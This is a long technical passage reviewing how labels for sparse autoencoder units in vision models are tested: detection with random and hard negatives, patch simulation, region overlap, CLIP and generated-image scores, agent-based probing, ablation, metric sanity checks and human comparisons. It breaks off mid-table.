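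Across all 1,000 images, the judge predicts activation for 40 and is right about ten of them. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1, and the F1 for activating images is 0.40, which shows that the label is poor.

A balanced test uses the ten golden retrievers and ten of the other 990 images. Only 30 of those 990 show dogs, so the ten negatives include 0.3 dogs on average. In 73 percent of draws they include none, and the label "dog" gets a perfect score. Its average F1 across all draws is about 0.98. The correct label, "golden retriever", would score 1.00, so the test can barely distinguish the two.

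Testing more images of the same kind doesn't change this average. With 100 images in each class, about three of the random negatives would be dogs, and the F1 would again be about 0.98. A larger sample does, however, allow a better estimate of precision in the full image set. If a share $\pi$ of all images activates the unit, and the judge says yes to a share $R$ of the activating images and $f$ of the others, the precision is

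$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

In the example, $\pi = 0.01$, $R = 1$ and $f = 30/990$, which gives the correct precision of 0.25. But $f$ is hard to estimate. A sample of 100 random negatives might easily contain one or five false positives instead of the expected three, and the estimated precision would then be 0.50 or 0.17. A sample of ten would usually contain none, and the estimate would be 1.

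Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of random negatives. Most of their text units are active on less than 0.1 percent of the data, so a random excerpt rarely contains the word that would show whether the unit needs a particular context.

The problem is probably smaller in Meissen and colleagues' tests. Their SAEs keep about 20 units active per image, so a typical face unit is active on roughly 4 percent of the faces. The negatives are all faces too, so they are harder to tell apart from the positives than random photographs would be in a test of a dog unit.

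Random negatives also fail to expose a wrong label when it names something that usually appears with the real trigger. Meissen and colleagues derive a rough formula for the wrong label's score. Suppose a unit tracks its true concept with an F1 of $\phi$, and a share $c$ of images with the true concept also fit the wrong label, and vice versa. The wrong label then scores about $c\,\phi$. If a unit tracks branches with $\phi = 0.95$, and $c = 0.9$ for birds and branches, the label "bird" would score about 0.86. A correct label could score the same if its unit tracked the concept less closely, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

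### Hard negatives

The test needs hard negatives to expose such errors. These are images that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the unit. If the ten negatives in the example are all dogs of other breeds, the judge with the label "dog" says yes to all 20 images. Its accuracy falls to 0.5 and its averaged F1 to 0.33, while both stay at 1.00 with the label "golden retriever". The label "bird" for a unit that responds to branches would similarly fail on pictures of birds in flight.

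Hard negatives are difficult to find without already knowing the right label. Paulo and colleagues suggest using other units of the same SAE to find them. Units with similar decoder directions often represent related concepts, so the neighbours of a golden retriever unit might respond to Labradors or spaniels. Images that activate a neighbour but not the unit itself are good candidates. Similar units often activate together, so images that activate both must be excluded. Otherwise, a correct prediction that the unit activates would be counted as an error.

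*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this approach for text models. The test for each unit includes up to 50 random excerpts on which the unit is inactive, and up to 50 on which it is inactive but a unit with a similar decoder direction is active. The study reports separate scores for these two sets. Two language models write labels, and each judges the labels the other wrote.

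The test could also include exceptions to the label. To find them, the software could rank a large image collection by CLIP similarity to the word "dog" and take the best matches that don't activate the unit. This targets precision directly and works even if the SAE has no unit for a related concept. It would fail for labels that CLIP can't distinguish well, such as those about relations between objects.

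Paulo and colleagues cite text studies in which a significant fraction of labels didn't distinguish between similar units. The closest result for vision is the image-pair test of Gu and colleagues, in which a judge given only a text label did moderately better than guessing on similar pictures of birds or cars. Many labels therefore seem to identify the general subject of the images but not the detail that activates the unit.

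Scores on hard negatives don't estimate precision in ordinary use, because real image collections contain far fewer near misses. In the example, "dog" has a precision of 0.5 on the hard set and 0.25 on all images, where the other dogs outnumber the golden retrievers three to one. The judge may also confuse golden retrievers with Labradors, so a correct label can score lower. Reporting scores on random and hard negatives side by side, as the text study does, makes it easier to see whether a label fails in general or only on fine distinctions.

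### Simulation on image patches

Chiaburu and colleagues brought simulation to vision by translating images into text. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The software divides each image into a grid of four by four patches, and LLaVA 1.5 describes the texture, shapes and colours in each patch.
2. For each unit, the software finds the ten images with the highest average activation and converts the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
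3. A language model reads the 80 captions from five of these images, together with the unit's activation on each patch, and writes a label.
4. The same language model receives the label and 160 captions from ten other images, and predicts the activation on every patch. Five of these images are the rest of the top ten, and five are random.
5. The unit's score is the Pearson correlation between the 160 predicted and real activations.

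The label for one unit in an SAE on DINOv2 described green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. The judge predicted activations of 9 for a patch of tall grass and 0 for a patch of water, but the real values were 5 and 2. Many of its predictions were too extreme, but they mostly rose and fell with the real activations, and the score was 0.76.

The researchers tested 27 configurations, combining three types of SAE, three vision encoders and three image sets. Every dictionary has 12,288 units, and they averaged the scores of up to 200 units in each configuration. The averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The table shows the range for each SAE type. Its last column gives the results for SigLIP, the only one of the three encoders that comes from a VLM.

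| SAE | Units on per patch | All encoders | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,150 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,450 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

Matching pursuit selects one unit at a time, subtracts its contribution from the vector, and repeats this 100 times.

The low TopK scores are weak evidence about the TopK SAEs in most VLM studies, which keep far fewer units active, such as 25 of 8,192 in the SAE of Ferrando and colleagues. The TopK SAEs tested here activate a fifth of their units at every patch, and the ReLU SAEs activate half. When so many units contribute to every vector, there is less reason to expect each one to have a simple meaning.

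### The shuffled-caption control

A judge could get a positive score without using the content of the captions, for example by exploiting a regularity in how the prompt lists the patches. To check for this, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the patches of each unit and repeated the test. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the captions matching their patches.

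They ran this control on only one configuration, a ReLU SAE on DINOv2 with bird photographs. The control also doesn't show how much the label itself contributes. On bird photographs, a vague label such as "feathers" might predict many units moderately well. Giving each unit another unit's label while keeping the captions unchanged would measure the label's contribution, much like the random labels of Paulo and colleagues.

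The score also depends on the language model that writes and applies the labels. On the same configuration, it was 0.20 with a Gemma 4 model of 2 billion parameters, 0.33 with one of 4 billion, 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion. The SAE was the same each time, so the low result for the smallest model reflects the model's limits and not the units'. (In a user study, the scores agreed moderately with those of human judges.)

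### Where patch predictions help and where they mislead

Simulation on patches can catch contextual bias that detection misses. Suppose a unit responds to branches but is labelled "bird". Each of the five activating test images shows a bird on four patches, a branch on four others and sky on the rest, and the five random images show neither a bird nor a branch. In a detection test, the judge correctly classifies all ten images. In a simulation test, the judge predicts high activations on the bird patches and none on the branch patches, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations is −0.14. With the label "branch", the correlation would be 1.

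Some of the real labels may have failed in this way. In the configuration with the lowest average, a TopK SAE on bird photographs, the median score was close to zero, but 43 percent of the units had a correlation significantly different from zero. Many of these correlations were probably negative. The exact share is uncertain because the significance test treats all 160 patches as independent, although patches from the same image tend to be similar.

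A label can also score well without identifying where in an image the unit is active. Suppose a unit responds to tree trunks, which cover half the patches in the five activating images, and its label is "forest". If the judge predicts the same activation for every patch of those images and zero for the random ones, the correlation is 0.58, higher than any of the 27 averages. This is possible because much of the variation in activation is between the activating and random images. As in a detection test, the random images are also unlikely to contain near misses.

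### What the captions lose

The judge never sees the images, so it can't use anything LLaVA leaves out of a caption. The instruction to describe texture, shapes and colours suits a unit for ripples on water, but works less well for facial expressions or fine differences between species. LLaVA can also add errors, such as calling a blurred patch of sky a lake. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most frequent words in the resulting labels were mostly generic, and expect this to make the predictions less accurate.

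The fixed grid can also cut an object into pieces that LLaVA fails to recognise, and a relation such as "bird on a branch" may span several patches without appearing in any single caption. The software averages the encoder's finer patches within each grid cell, which weakens the signal from small triggers.

A low score may therefore mean that the unit has no clear meaning, that LLaVA missed the relevant detail, or that the language model failed to find the pattern or apply the label. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer VLMs could write labels and predict patch activations directly from the images. This would avoid losing detail in captioning, but the choice of grid and test images would still affect the score.

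## Testing a label with image regions, generated images and interventions

Detection and simulation depend on a language model to apply the label correctly. Other tests use different models. A segmentation model can mark the image regions that match the label, CLIP can compare the label with the images that activate the unit, and a diffusion model can generate images from the label so that researchers can check whether they activate the unit. These tests all examine what activates a unit. To test the unit's effect on the model, researchers change its activation and observe how the output changes.

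### Region overlap

The overlap test starts from a label and the $k$ images that activate the unit most. In each image $I$, a segmentation model marks everything the label names. The software compares this mask, $M_{\mathrm{seg}}$, with the set of patches where the unit's activation is above zero, $M_{\mathrm{unit}}$. The score is the average IoU:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{I} \frac{|M_{\mathrm{seg}} \cap M_{\mathrm{unit}}|}{|M_{\mathrm{seg}} \cup M_{\mathrm{unit}}|}.$$

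Zhang and colleagues compute it on the five images the explainer saw. Ferrando and colleagues instead use the top five from 50,000 separate ImageNet images, so a label that fits only the explainer's images should score lower.

Suppose an image is divided into a four-by-four grid of patches, with a bird on four patches, a branch on five others and sky on the rest. The unit is active on four of the branch patches and on one bird patch next to them. The table shows how four labels would score.

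| Label | Patches marked | Marked and active | Marked or active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Branch" | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| "Bird" | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |
| "Bird on a branch" | 9 | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |
| "Outdoor scene" | 16 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |

The low score for "bird" shows why this test is good at catching contextual bias. But "outdoor scene" scores more than twice as high as "bird", though it gives almost no information about the unit. If the mask covers the whole image, it contains every active patch, and the IoU is the share of patches on which the unit is active. Vague labels can therefore get fairly high scores for units that are active over large areas.

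Correct labels can also score badly. If the unit were active on only two of the five branch patches, "branch" could score at most 0.4. A label such as "converging lines" describes something that has no outline for a segmentation model to mark.

The test also can't tell "dog" from "golden retriever" when every image shows a golden retriever, because both labels have the same mask.

### CLIP score

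The CLIP score uses the same images with the inactive patches masked. CLIP computes a vector for the label and one for each masked image, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the label's vector and the image vectors. This test doesn't need a segmentation model, so it also works for labels that name something without an outline. Zhang and colleagues used only this test for InstructBLIP because that model has only 32 image tokens.

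The average scores fall within a narrow range, from 0.182 to 0.199, across all the labelling methods, layers and models that Ferrando and colleagues compared. One likely reason is CLIP's modality gap, which keeps most cosines between images and texts low. The masks may also contribute, because a few patches on a blank background look unlike the images CLIP learned from. Labels about relations between objects, which CLIP handles poorly, may also get low scores.

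### Images drawn from the label

*CoSy* introduced a general test based on generated images in 2024, for the ordinary neurons of vision models. It has three steps:

1. A text-to-image model draws a set of pictures from the label.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of real photographs, and the software records the neuron's average activation on each.
3. A score compares the two sets of activations.

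The main score is the AUROC. If $A_0$ contains the activations on the control photographs and $A_1$ those on the generated images, it is

$$\frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 if the generated image activates the neuron more and 0 otherwise. A second score, the mean activation difference, subtracts the control average from the average on generated images and divides by the standard deviation of the control activations. *LINE* (2026), on a newer labelling method, still uses the same steps and scores.

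In their version for SAE units, Ferrando and colleagues generate images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and take control photographs from the ImageNet test set. They report the AUROC and the plain average activation on the generated images. Dividing that average by the control standard deviation, as in *CoSy*, would make it easier to compare between SAEs.

For SAE units, the formula should count each tie as half a win instead of giving it no credit. Ordinary neurons rarely have exactly the same activation on two images, but an SAE unit is often at zero on both. Suppose a label is useless, and the unit activates on 10 percent of the generated images and 10 percent of the photographs. Both activations are zero in 81 percent of pairs, so the original formula gives about 0.10. Counting ties as half a win raises this to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

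### Checks on the generated images

The test only works if the generated images show what the label says and the network responds to them as it does to photographs. *CoSy* checked both on ImageNet classes, where real photographs were available. It compared two text-to-image models and five prompts on 50 classes. Stable Diffusion XL with a detailed prompt came closest to real photographs, as measured by CLIP. For sets of scenes, a general prompt such as "photo of" worked better than one that asked for a close-up. In four classifiers, the generated images activated the matching output neurons slightly more than real photographs did, but the two distributions overlapped strongly.

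They then scored labels known to be right or wrong. Each output neuron of an ImageNet classifier stands for one class, so the class name is the correct label. Across 50 neurons per classifier, the correct names had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The scores clearly separated right labels from wrong ones, but class names describe objects that are easy to depict, and most hidden units have no such name.

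The test worked less well on abstract labels. MILAN's labels for hidden neurons had average scores between 0.44 and 0.65, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect's. MILAN often wrote labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. The low scores therefore don't show how many of these labels were wrong. The researchers argue that a label nobody can picture is also a poor explanation. That is a fair criticism of the label "nothing", but less fair of "white areas".

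Labels that are too narrow usually pass. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures generated from the label "golden retriever puppy on grass" will activate it reliably, and the AUROC will be close to 1. The test penalises labels that are too broad only to the extent that the generator draws varied pictures. Suppose a unit responds only to golden retrievers, which appear in 1 percent of the control photographs, but its label is "dog". If 30 percent of the generated dogs are golden retrievers, the AUROC is about 0.65, counting ties as half. If nearly all of them are, the AUROC is close to 1 despite the error.

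### An agent that chooses its own test images

Ferrando and colleagues name MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, 2024) as one source of their generated-image scores. MAIA uses generated images while searching for a label. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a VLM receives a question about what a neuron encodes, calls a set of tools, and proposes and checks hypotheses over several rounds before it answers.

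*AnyBottle* (2026) applies the agent to SAE units and includes the agent's instructions. The agent writes short programs that can fetch the unit's top images, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on any of them. The instructions recommend trying one to three prompts or edits at a time and updating the hypotheses after each result. After 25 rounds, the agent has to settle on a description and a short label.

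Editing an image can separate things that usually appear together. For the branch unit, the agent could take a picture of a bird on a branch, remove the bird and measure the activation again. If the activation barely changes, the label "bird" is wrong. An ordinary generated-image test can't make this comparison. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which builds on MAIA's tools, describes this kind of edit as a controlled counterfactual. The result depends on the quality of the image editor, though, and would be misleading if the editor repainted the branch while removing the bird.

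A label MAIA chooses still needs a separate test. MAIA tends to choose labels whose generated images activate the unit, so a high score on more images from the same generator is partly a result of that selection. Real photographs would be a more independent check.

MAIA is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with GPT-4o on two ImageNet models, at a cost of about $65 per 100 neurons for one and $116 for the other. These costs include retrying roughly 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, that received no description the first time. At those prices, labelling an SAE with 131,072 units would cost between $85,000 and $152,000. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, and *AnyBottle* includes a shortened prompt for VLMs that run locally.

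### Scoring labels from random directions

Scores for real labels are hard to judge without knowing how wrong labels would score. Ferrando and colleagues made this comparison for 1,000 units in the middle layer of Gemma 3's vision encoder. They generated labels by steering on a white image with either the unit's own decoder direction, a random direction of the same length, or the direction of another, randomly chosen unit. They scored all the labels against the original unit.

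| Direction used to write the label | Overlap (IoU) | CLIP score | AUROC | Average activation on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit's own | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.691 | 0.353 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.439 | 0.008 |
| Another unit's | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.448 | 0.008 |

The scores based on generated images separate real labels from random ones best. With random labels, the AUROC falls from well above 0.5 to slightly below it, and the average activation falls nearly to zero. Overlap falls by about a quarter, and the CLIP score by only 4 percent.

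Random directions got a higher CLIP score than other units' directions, which is somewhat surprising. This may be because a random direction produces a vague description that fits any image a little, whereas another unit's direction produces a specific description of the wrong thing. Ferrando and colleagues don't print these labels, so this is hard to check. If this explanation is right, the CLIP score mainly penalises specific errors rather than vagueness.

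A CLIP score alone is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. The hybrid method scored 0.193 on the same 1,000 units, 0.007 above ordinary steering, which scored 0.007 above random directions. If a paper reports only CLIP scores, a gain of that size could come from better labels or from another difference, such as wording.

A unit's top images often share large regions that many labels would partly cover, so the more relevant question is whether another label would fit the same images as well. Ferrando and colleagues test this by keeping the images and replacing the label. Zhang and colleagues' baseline keeps the label and replaces the images, so it doesn't answer that question.

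Ferrando and colleagues' coverage filter uses an overlap threshold of 0.2, which is only 0.004 below the average for real steering labels. The filter therefore probably rejects a large share of them, including correct labels for small or scattered triggers. It will still pass some meaningless labels, particularly for units that are active over large areas.

A better threshold would be specific to each unit. One could score the unit's images with its own label and with 19 labels from other units, and keep the label only if it ranks first. An unrelated label would pass 5 percent of the time, however large the unit's active area. The ranking test of Lanza and colleagues works similarly. This takes almost no extra computation for the CLIP score, but for overlap the segmentation model would have to run 20 times as often.

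Even the AUROC is less decisive for a single unit than for an average over many. In *CoSy*, the AUROCs of random class names had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.23. If they were roughly normally distributed, 13 to 18 percent of the random names would score above 0.691, the average for real labels in the table. The share for SAE units could be higher or lower, because *CoSy* tested other models with other kinds of neurons, and Ferrando and colleagues don't report how much their control scores varied.

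### Why an active patch need not be the cause

Overlap and CLIP scores both assume that the unit's trigger is where the unit is active. In the later layers of a vision encoder this can be false, because each attention layer mixes information between patches. Leaving out some details, the layer changes the vector $h_p$ at patch $p$ to

$$h'_p = h_p + \sum_q a_{pq}\,v_q,$$

where $v_q$ is information from patch $q$ and the weight $a_{pq}$ says how much of it patch $p$ takes up.

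Han and colleagues' "Despair" unit needs both spilled pills and a frowning face, but it is most active on a patch of floor. Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the floor patch takes up information from the pills with a weight of 0.6 and from the face with a weight of 0.3. The unit's encoder gives the pills and the face a value of 5 each, adds nothing for the floor itself, and subtracts 4 from the total. With both present, the activation is 3 + 1.5 − 4 = 0.5. With only the pills it would be −1, and with only the face −2.5, but the SAE sets both to zero.

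In this image, the correct label "spilled pills and a frowning face" would have zero overlap, and "floor" might score well. The CLIP score would be wrong for the same reason. The generated-image test avoids this error because it records activation over the whole image, regardless of location.

Han and colleagues use AttnLRP, an attribution method designed for attention layers, to trace a unit's activation back to image patches. The method passes the activation backwards through the SAE's encoder and the layers of CLIP, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. They call the resulting map of patches the unit's effective receptive field.

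In a check that adds patches to a blank image, AttnLRP did better than three other attribution methods. Attribution helped a little even for units whose activation is in the right place. For example, the map for a unit that responds to roaring faces shows that its response depends on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth.

The check uses mostly blank images, which are unlike anything in CLIP's training data, so the activation may return in a different way than it arose in the full photograph. The plots of the results have no printed values, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

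These maps could improve the overlap test. The software could compare the label's mask with the smallest set of patches that accounts for, say, 80 percent of the attribution, instead of with the active patches. Han and colleagues don't score labels this way. The change would probably make little difference in early layers, where they found few displaced activations, all of them in units on the CLS token.

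### Switching a unit off

The tests described so far don't show whether the model uses the unit. Stevens and colleagues test this by changing the unit's activation and comparing the model's output before and after. They encode a vector with the SAE, change the activation, decode the result and add the reconstruction error back, so that only the unit's contribution changes. This is equivalent to the edit that Gu and colleagues make before they decode a picture.

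They used the procedure with two simple classifiers. One identifies 200 bird species from CLIP's vectors and is right 79.9 percent of the time. The other uses DINOv2's vectors to assign a class, such as sand or water, to each region of an image. The table lists some of their examples.

| Apparent meaning of the unit | Output before | Output after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
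| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| Black necklace pattern | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |
| Sand | Sand | "Earth, ground" and "water" |
| Bed | Bed | "Pillow" and "table" |

The bird examples are fairly convincing because the new species resembles the old one but lacks the trait named in the label. For example, gray kingbirds look like tropical kingbirds without the yellow chest. In the region examples, the classes in the rest of the picture stayed the same even though the edit covered every patch.

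However, Stevens and colleagues chose the examples by hand and don't report how often suppression has the predicted effect. They also don't test whether suppressing an unrelated but equally active unit might push a borderline prediction to the next most likely species. A stronger test would include this control and count how often the prediction changes across all pictures of blue jays.

One of their examples suggests that a label is too narrow. When they suppressed a unit that seemed to respond to cars, the classifier also stopped detecting a van. The unit may respond to vans too, or the edit may have been strong enough to affect patches where the unit was off. Measuring the unit's activation on vans would help show which explanation is right, but it would test what activates the unit rather than what suppressing it does.

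A label can be correct even if turning off its unit has no visible effect on the model's output. If several units carry information about blue feathers, the classifier may still recognise a blue jay with one of them turned off. The label "blue feathers" would still correctly describe the unit's input, but the unit's own effect would be too small to see.

### Units with the same name and different effects

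Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of similar units directly. Li trained five SAEs from different random starts on the same layer of a vision encoder, and matched each unit with the unit in another SAE whose decoder direction was most similar, using each unit only once. Li then removed each of the two units separately and recorded how the encoder's output changed. With $\delta$ as the first change and $\delta'$ as the second, the error of the match is

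$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

Twelve percent of pairs passed in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 percent in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 percent in layer 11 of DINOv2 with an SAE half the size. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed. Units with similar directions therefore often have similar effects, but knowing what a unit does isn't enough to conclude that its counterpart in a newly trained SAE does the same.

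To test whether units with the same effect also have the same name, Li named a unit after a COCO object category if that category's hand-drawn masks covered at least half of the unit's total activation, and did so again on new images. This rule is stricter about location than IoU but doesn't penalise a unit for covering only part of an object. Li could name only 3, 11 and 50 of the 640 sampled units in the three settings, mainly because COCO has masks for whole objects, not textures or parts. For a typical unit, the best category's masks covered only 8 to 10 percent of the activation.

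Where both units in a pair had a name, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. This suggests that two units can respond to the same kind of object and still change the encoder's output differently when removed. Li considers the named units too few to settle the question, and the same unit can appear in several pairs. COCO's categories are also broad, so two units named "dog" might respond to different parts of a dog. The units in a failed pair may also differ only in the size of their effect, since a match with the same effect at a third of the size would have an error of 0.44 and fail.

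## Whether the test scores can be trusted

A high score is good evidence for a label only if wrong labels would score lower. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 metrics for this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took labels that fit a neuron well, damaged them in a known way and recorded whether the score fell.

The existing tests can be written in a common form so that their metrics can be compared. Each test compares two lists, with one entry for each input or part of an input, such as a pixel. List $a$ holds the unit's activations, and list $c$ records whether the label fits, based on human ratings, dataset annotations, a judge model or, for generated images, the prompts. A metric computes a score from $a$ and $c$. In this form, the tests from 19 earlier studies differ only in the metric, the source of $c$, the choice of inputs, and whether entries stand for whole inputs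 or parts.

### Labels that fit too much or too little

Oikarinen and colleagues use the example of a unit that responds to pets. The test set has two images of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is on for the dogs and the cat. IoU here counts whole images instead of areas.

| Label | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
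| "Pet" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is calculated only from images that activate the unit. It leaves out the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the unit, so the label "animal" scores as well as "pet" however many wild animals are in the test set. A study that shows raters only a unit's top images, as Rao and colleagues' did, measures only recall.

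The two sanity checks apply the same idea to thousands of inputs. The missing labels test marks each input that fits the label as not fitting with probability one half, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test marks randomly chosen inputs that don't fit as fitting, as if it were too broad. If the label fits $m$ of $n$ inputs, each of the others is marked as fitting with probability $m/(n-m)$, which doubles the number of fitting inputs on average.

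Metrics give scores from 0 to 1, and a score should fall by more than 0.001 when the label gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues pass a metric if its score falls this much for more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests, on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons with perfect labels. The table gives the percentages for the real neurons. The last column is from a separate test on neurons with known concepts, such as a classifier's output neurons. It shows how reliably the metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones (1 is perfect).

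| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 54 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, as *CoSy* uses it | 53 | 100 | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60 | 99 | 0.70 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88 | 60 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 94 | 100 | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94 | 100 | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 96 | 99 | 0.84 |
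| Cosine similarity | 99 | 99 | 0.87 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99 | 100 | 0.88 |

Only the last five pass. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Oikarinen and colleagues are wary of cosine similarity despite its good results, because it depends strongly on a neuron's average activation.

Most failures come from rare concepts. When a neuron is active on more than a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall detects extra labels. For rarer neurons, the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the label dominate metrics such as accuracy, so extra labels barely change the score. SAE units usually activate on few inputs, which makes their labels harder to test.

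### Good metrics on skewed samples

A metric that passes on a full set of inputs can fail on a selected subset. Correlation passes easily when the inputs are a random sample, but fails the extra labels test when half of the inputs come from the 0.2 percent that activate the neuron most. The simulation score of Chiaburu and colleagues uses a similar mix of five top-activating images and five random ones, so it is probably biased towards broad labels too.

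The detection F1 of Meissen and colleagues has a related problem because random negatives seldom include the images that would show a label is too broad, as in the golden retriever example. If a unit with a perfect label is on for 10 of 10,000 images, the extra labels test would lower its F1 from 1 to 0.67 over all images, but by only about 0.0005 in a balanced sample. The drop in a balanced sample would be about 0.02 for the face units, which are on more often.

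Region overlap is named after a metric that passes, but Zhang and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues compute it only on a unit's top images, so the score is unaffected by whether the label also fits other images in the collection. Tests with generated images tend to favour narrow labels instead. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to the list $c$, which marks the generated images as fitting the label but leaves out any other images that fit.

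The sanity checks cover only part of what can go wrong. They add random matches, whereas a real label that is too broad adds related things. The researchers repeated the test with real superclasses, however, and found almost the same results. More importantly, they took $c$ from annotations, so the checks don't test whether a judge applies the label correctly. They describe passing the checks as necessary for a reliable metric, not as sufficient.

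### The monosemanticity score

Some scores don't involve a label at all. The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues measures how similar a unit's activating images are. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$, computed from the vectors of a separate encoder (DINOv2), and let $\tilde a_n$ be the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is

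$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Image pairs count most toward the score when both images activate the unit strongly. Suppose a unit has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two parrots, 0.1 on a tulip and 0 on a lamp. If the similarity is 0.9 between the parrots and 0.1 between either parrot and the tulip, the score is 0.75. If the unit's activation on the tulip were 0.9, the score would fall to 0.36.

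Pach and colleagues tested the score with 71 people on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. Each of 1,000 questions showed the activating images of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Each question received three answers, and the majority answer was used. It agreed with the score in 82.8 percent of cases. Agreement was 100 percent when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 or more, but only 56.6 percent when they differed by less than 0.1. The score therefore works well for separating clear units from mixed ones but is of little use for ranking units with similar scores.

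The participants judged sets of images and never saw a label, so the study validates the monosemanticity score as a measure of coherence, not of label accuracy. If all of a unit's top images show a bird on a branch, the score is high whether the label is "bird", "branch" or "lamp". A unit with a low score can also have an accurate label. For example, a unit for converging lines might respond to images of railway tracks, corridors and bridges, which have dissimilar DINOv2 embeddings.

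The score also depends on the image set. If a unit's activations were unrelated to the images, its score would be roughly the average similarity of all pairs, which is higher for a collection of birds than for mixed photographs. A unit that activates on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. Comparing each unit with random activations on the same number of images would correct for both effects.

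### Two scores, two rankings

Chiaburu and colleagues computed the simulation score and the monosemanticity score for their 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder and image set, and report that the two do not correlate. The averages they print give a correlation of about −0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 27 data points.

The two scores disagree enough to lead someone to choose different SAEs. The ReLU SAE has the highest monosemanticity score and matching pursuit the lowest in all nine combinations of encoder and image set. TopK has the worst simulation score in all nine, and matching pursuit has the best in six.

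One likely reason is that the simulation score compares activations patch by patch, while the monosemanticity score compares whole images. A unit that responds reliably to a small patch of water can get a good simulation score even if the rest of each picture is different. Consistent with this, the monosemanticity scores of these patch-level SAEs are all below 0.11, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues put those of comparable image-level SAEs in the original work at roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

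The other measures, such as reconstruction quality and the similarity between decoder directions, did not predict either score well. Every SAE reconstructed at least 89 percent of the variance in the patch vectors, including those with simulation scores near zero.

These are averages over SAEs, so they don't show whether the two scores agree on individual units within one SAE. The 27 combinations also share encoders and image sets, so they are less informative than 27 independent cases. Still, a high value on one score doesn't remove the need to measure the other.

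### Human results for two units

To check the simulation score against people, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 participants the same task as the language model. The participants looked at images that activate a unit, described the concept, and then predicted the unit's activations on new images, using a scale from 0 to 2. The survey covered two units, one for branches and one for water.

For each new image, the researchers compared how well Gemma and the participants had predicted the activations. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). It was calculated from 14 images, because the unit was off everywhere in the other six and a correlation with constant values is undefined. The interval includes everything from almost no relation to a very strong one, and it may be too narrow, since images for the same unit are not fully independent.

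Even a precise figure would show only that people and Gemma do well on the same images. Someone who uses the score to compare labels needs to know whether people would rank the labels in the same order. Two units allow only one such comparison, and the order matched, since people and Gemma both did better on water.

| Unit | Gemma | Participants, average |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
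| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Gemma was better on both units, although it received only captions. Most participants named the right concept, so they apparently found it harder to turn a correct description into numbers. A low simulation score can therefore reflect the difficulty of the prediction task as well as a bad label.

### Expert labels with low scores

A study of text-model units shows how far a judge's scores can depart from what experts consider a good label. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 SAE units in Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability researchers wrote the first set after testing prompts and steering the model. An AI agent with similar tools produced the second. Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software, generated the third from text examples that activate each unit. The table gives the average scores in percent.

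| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Text similarity | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
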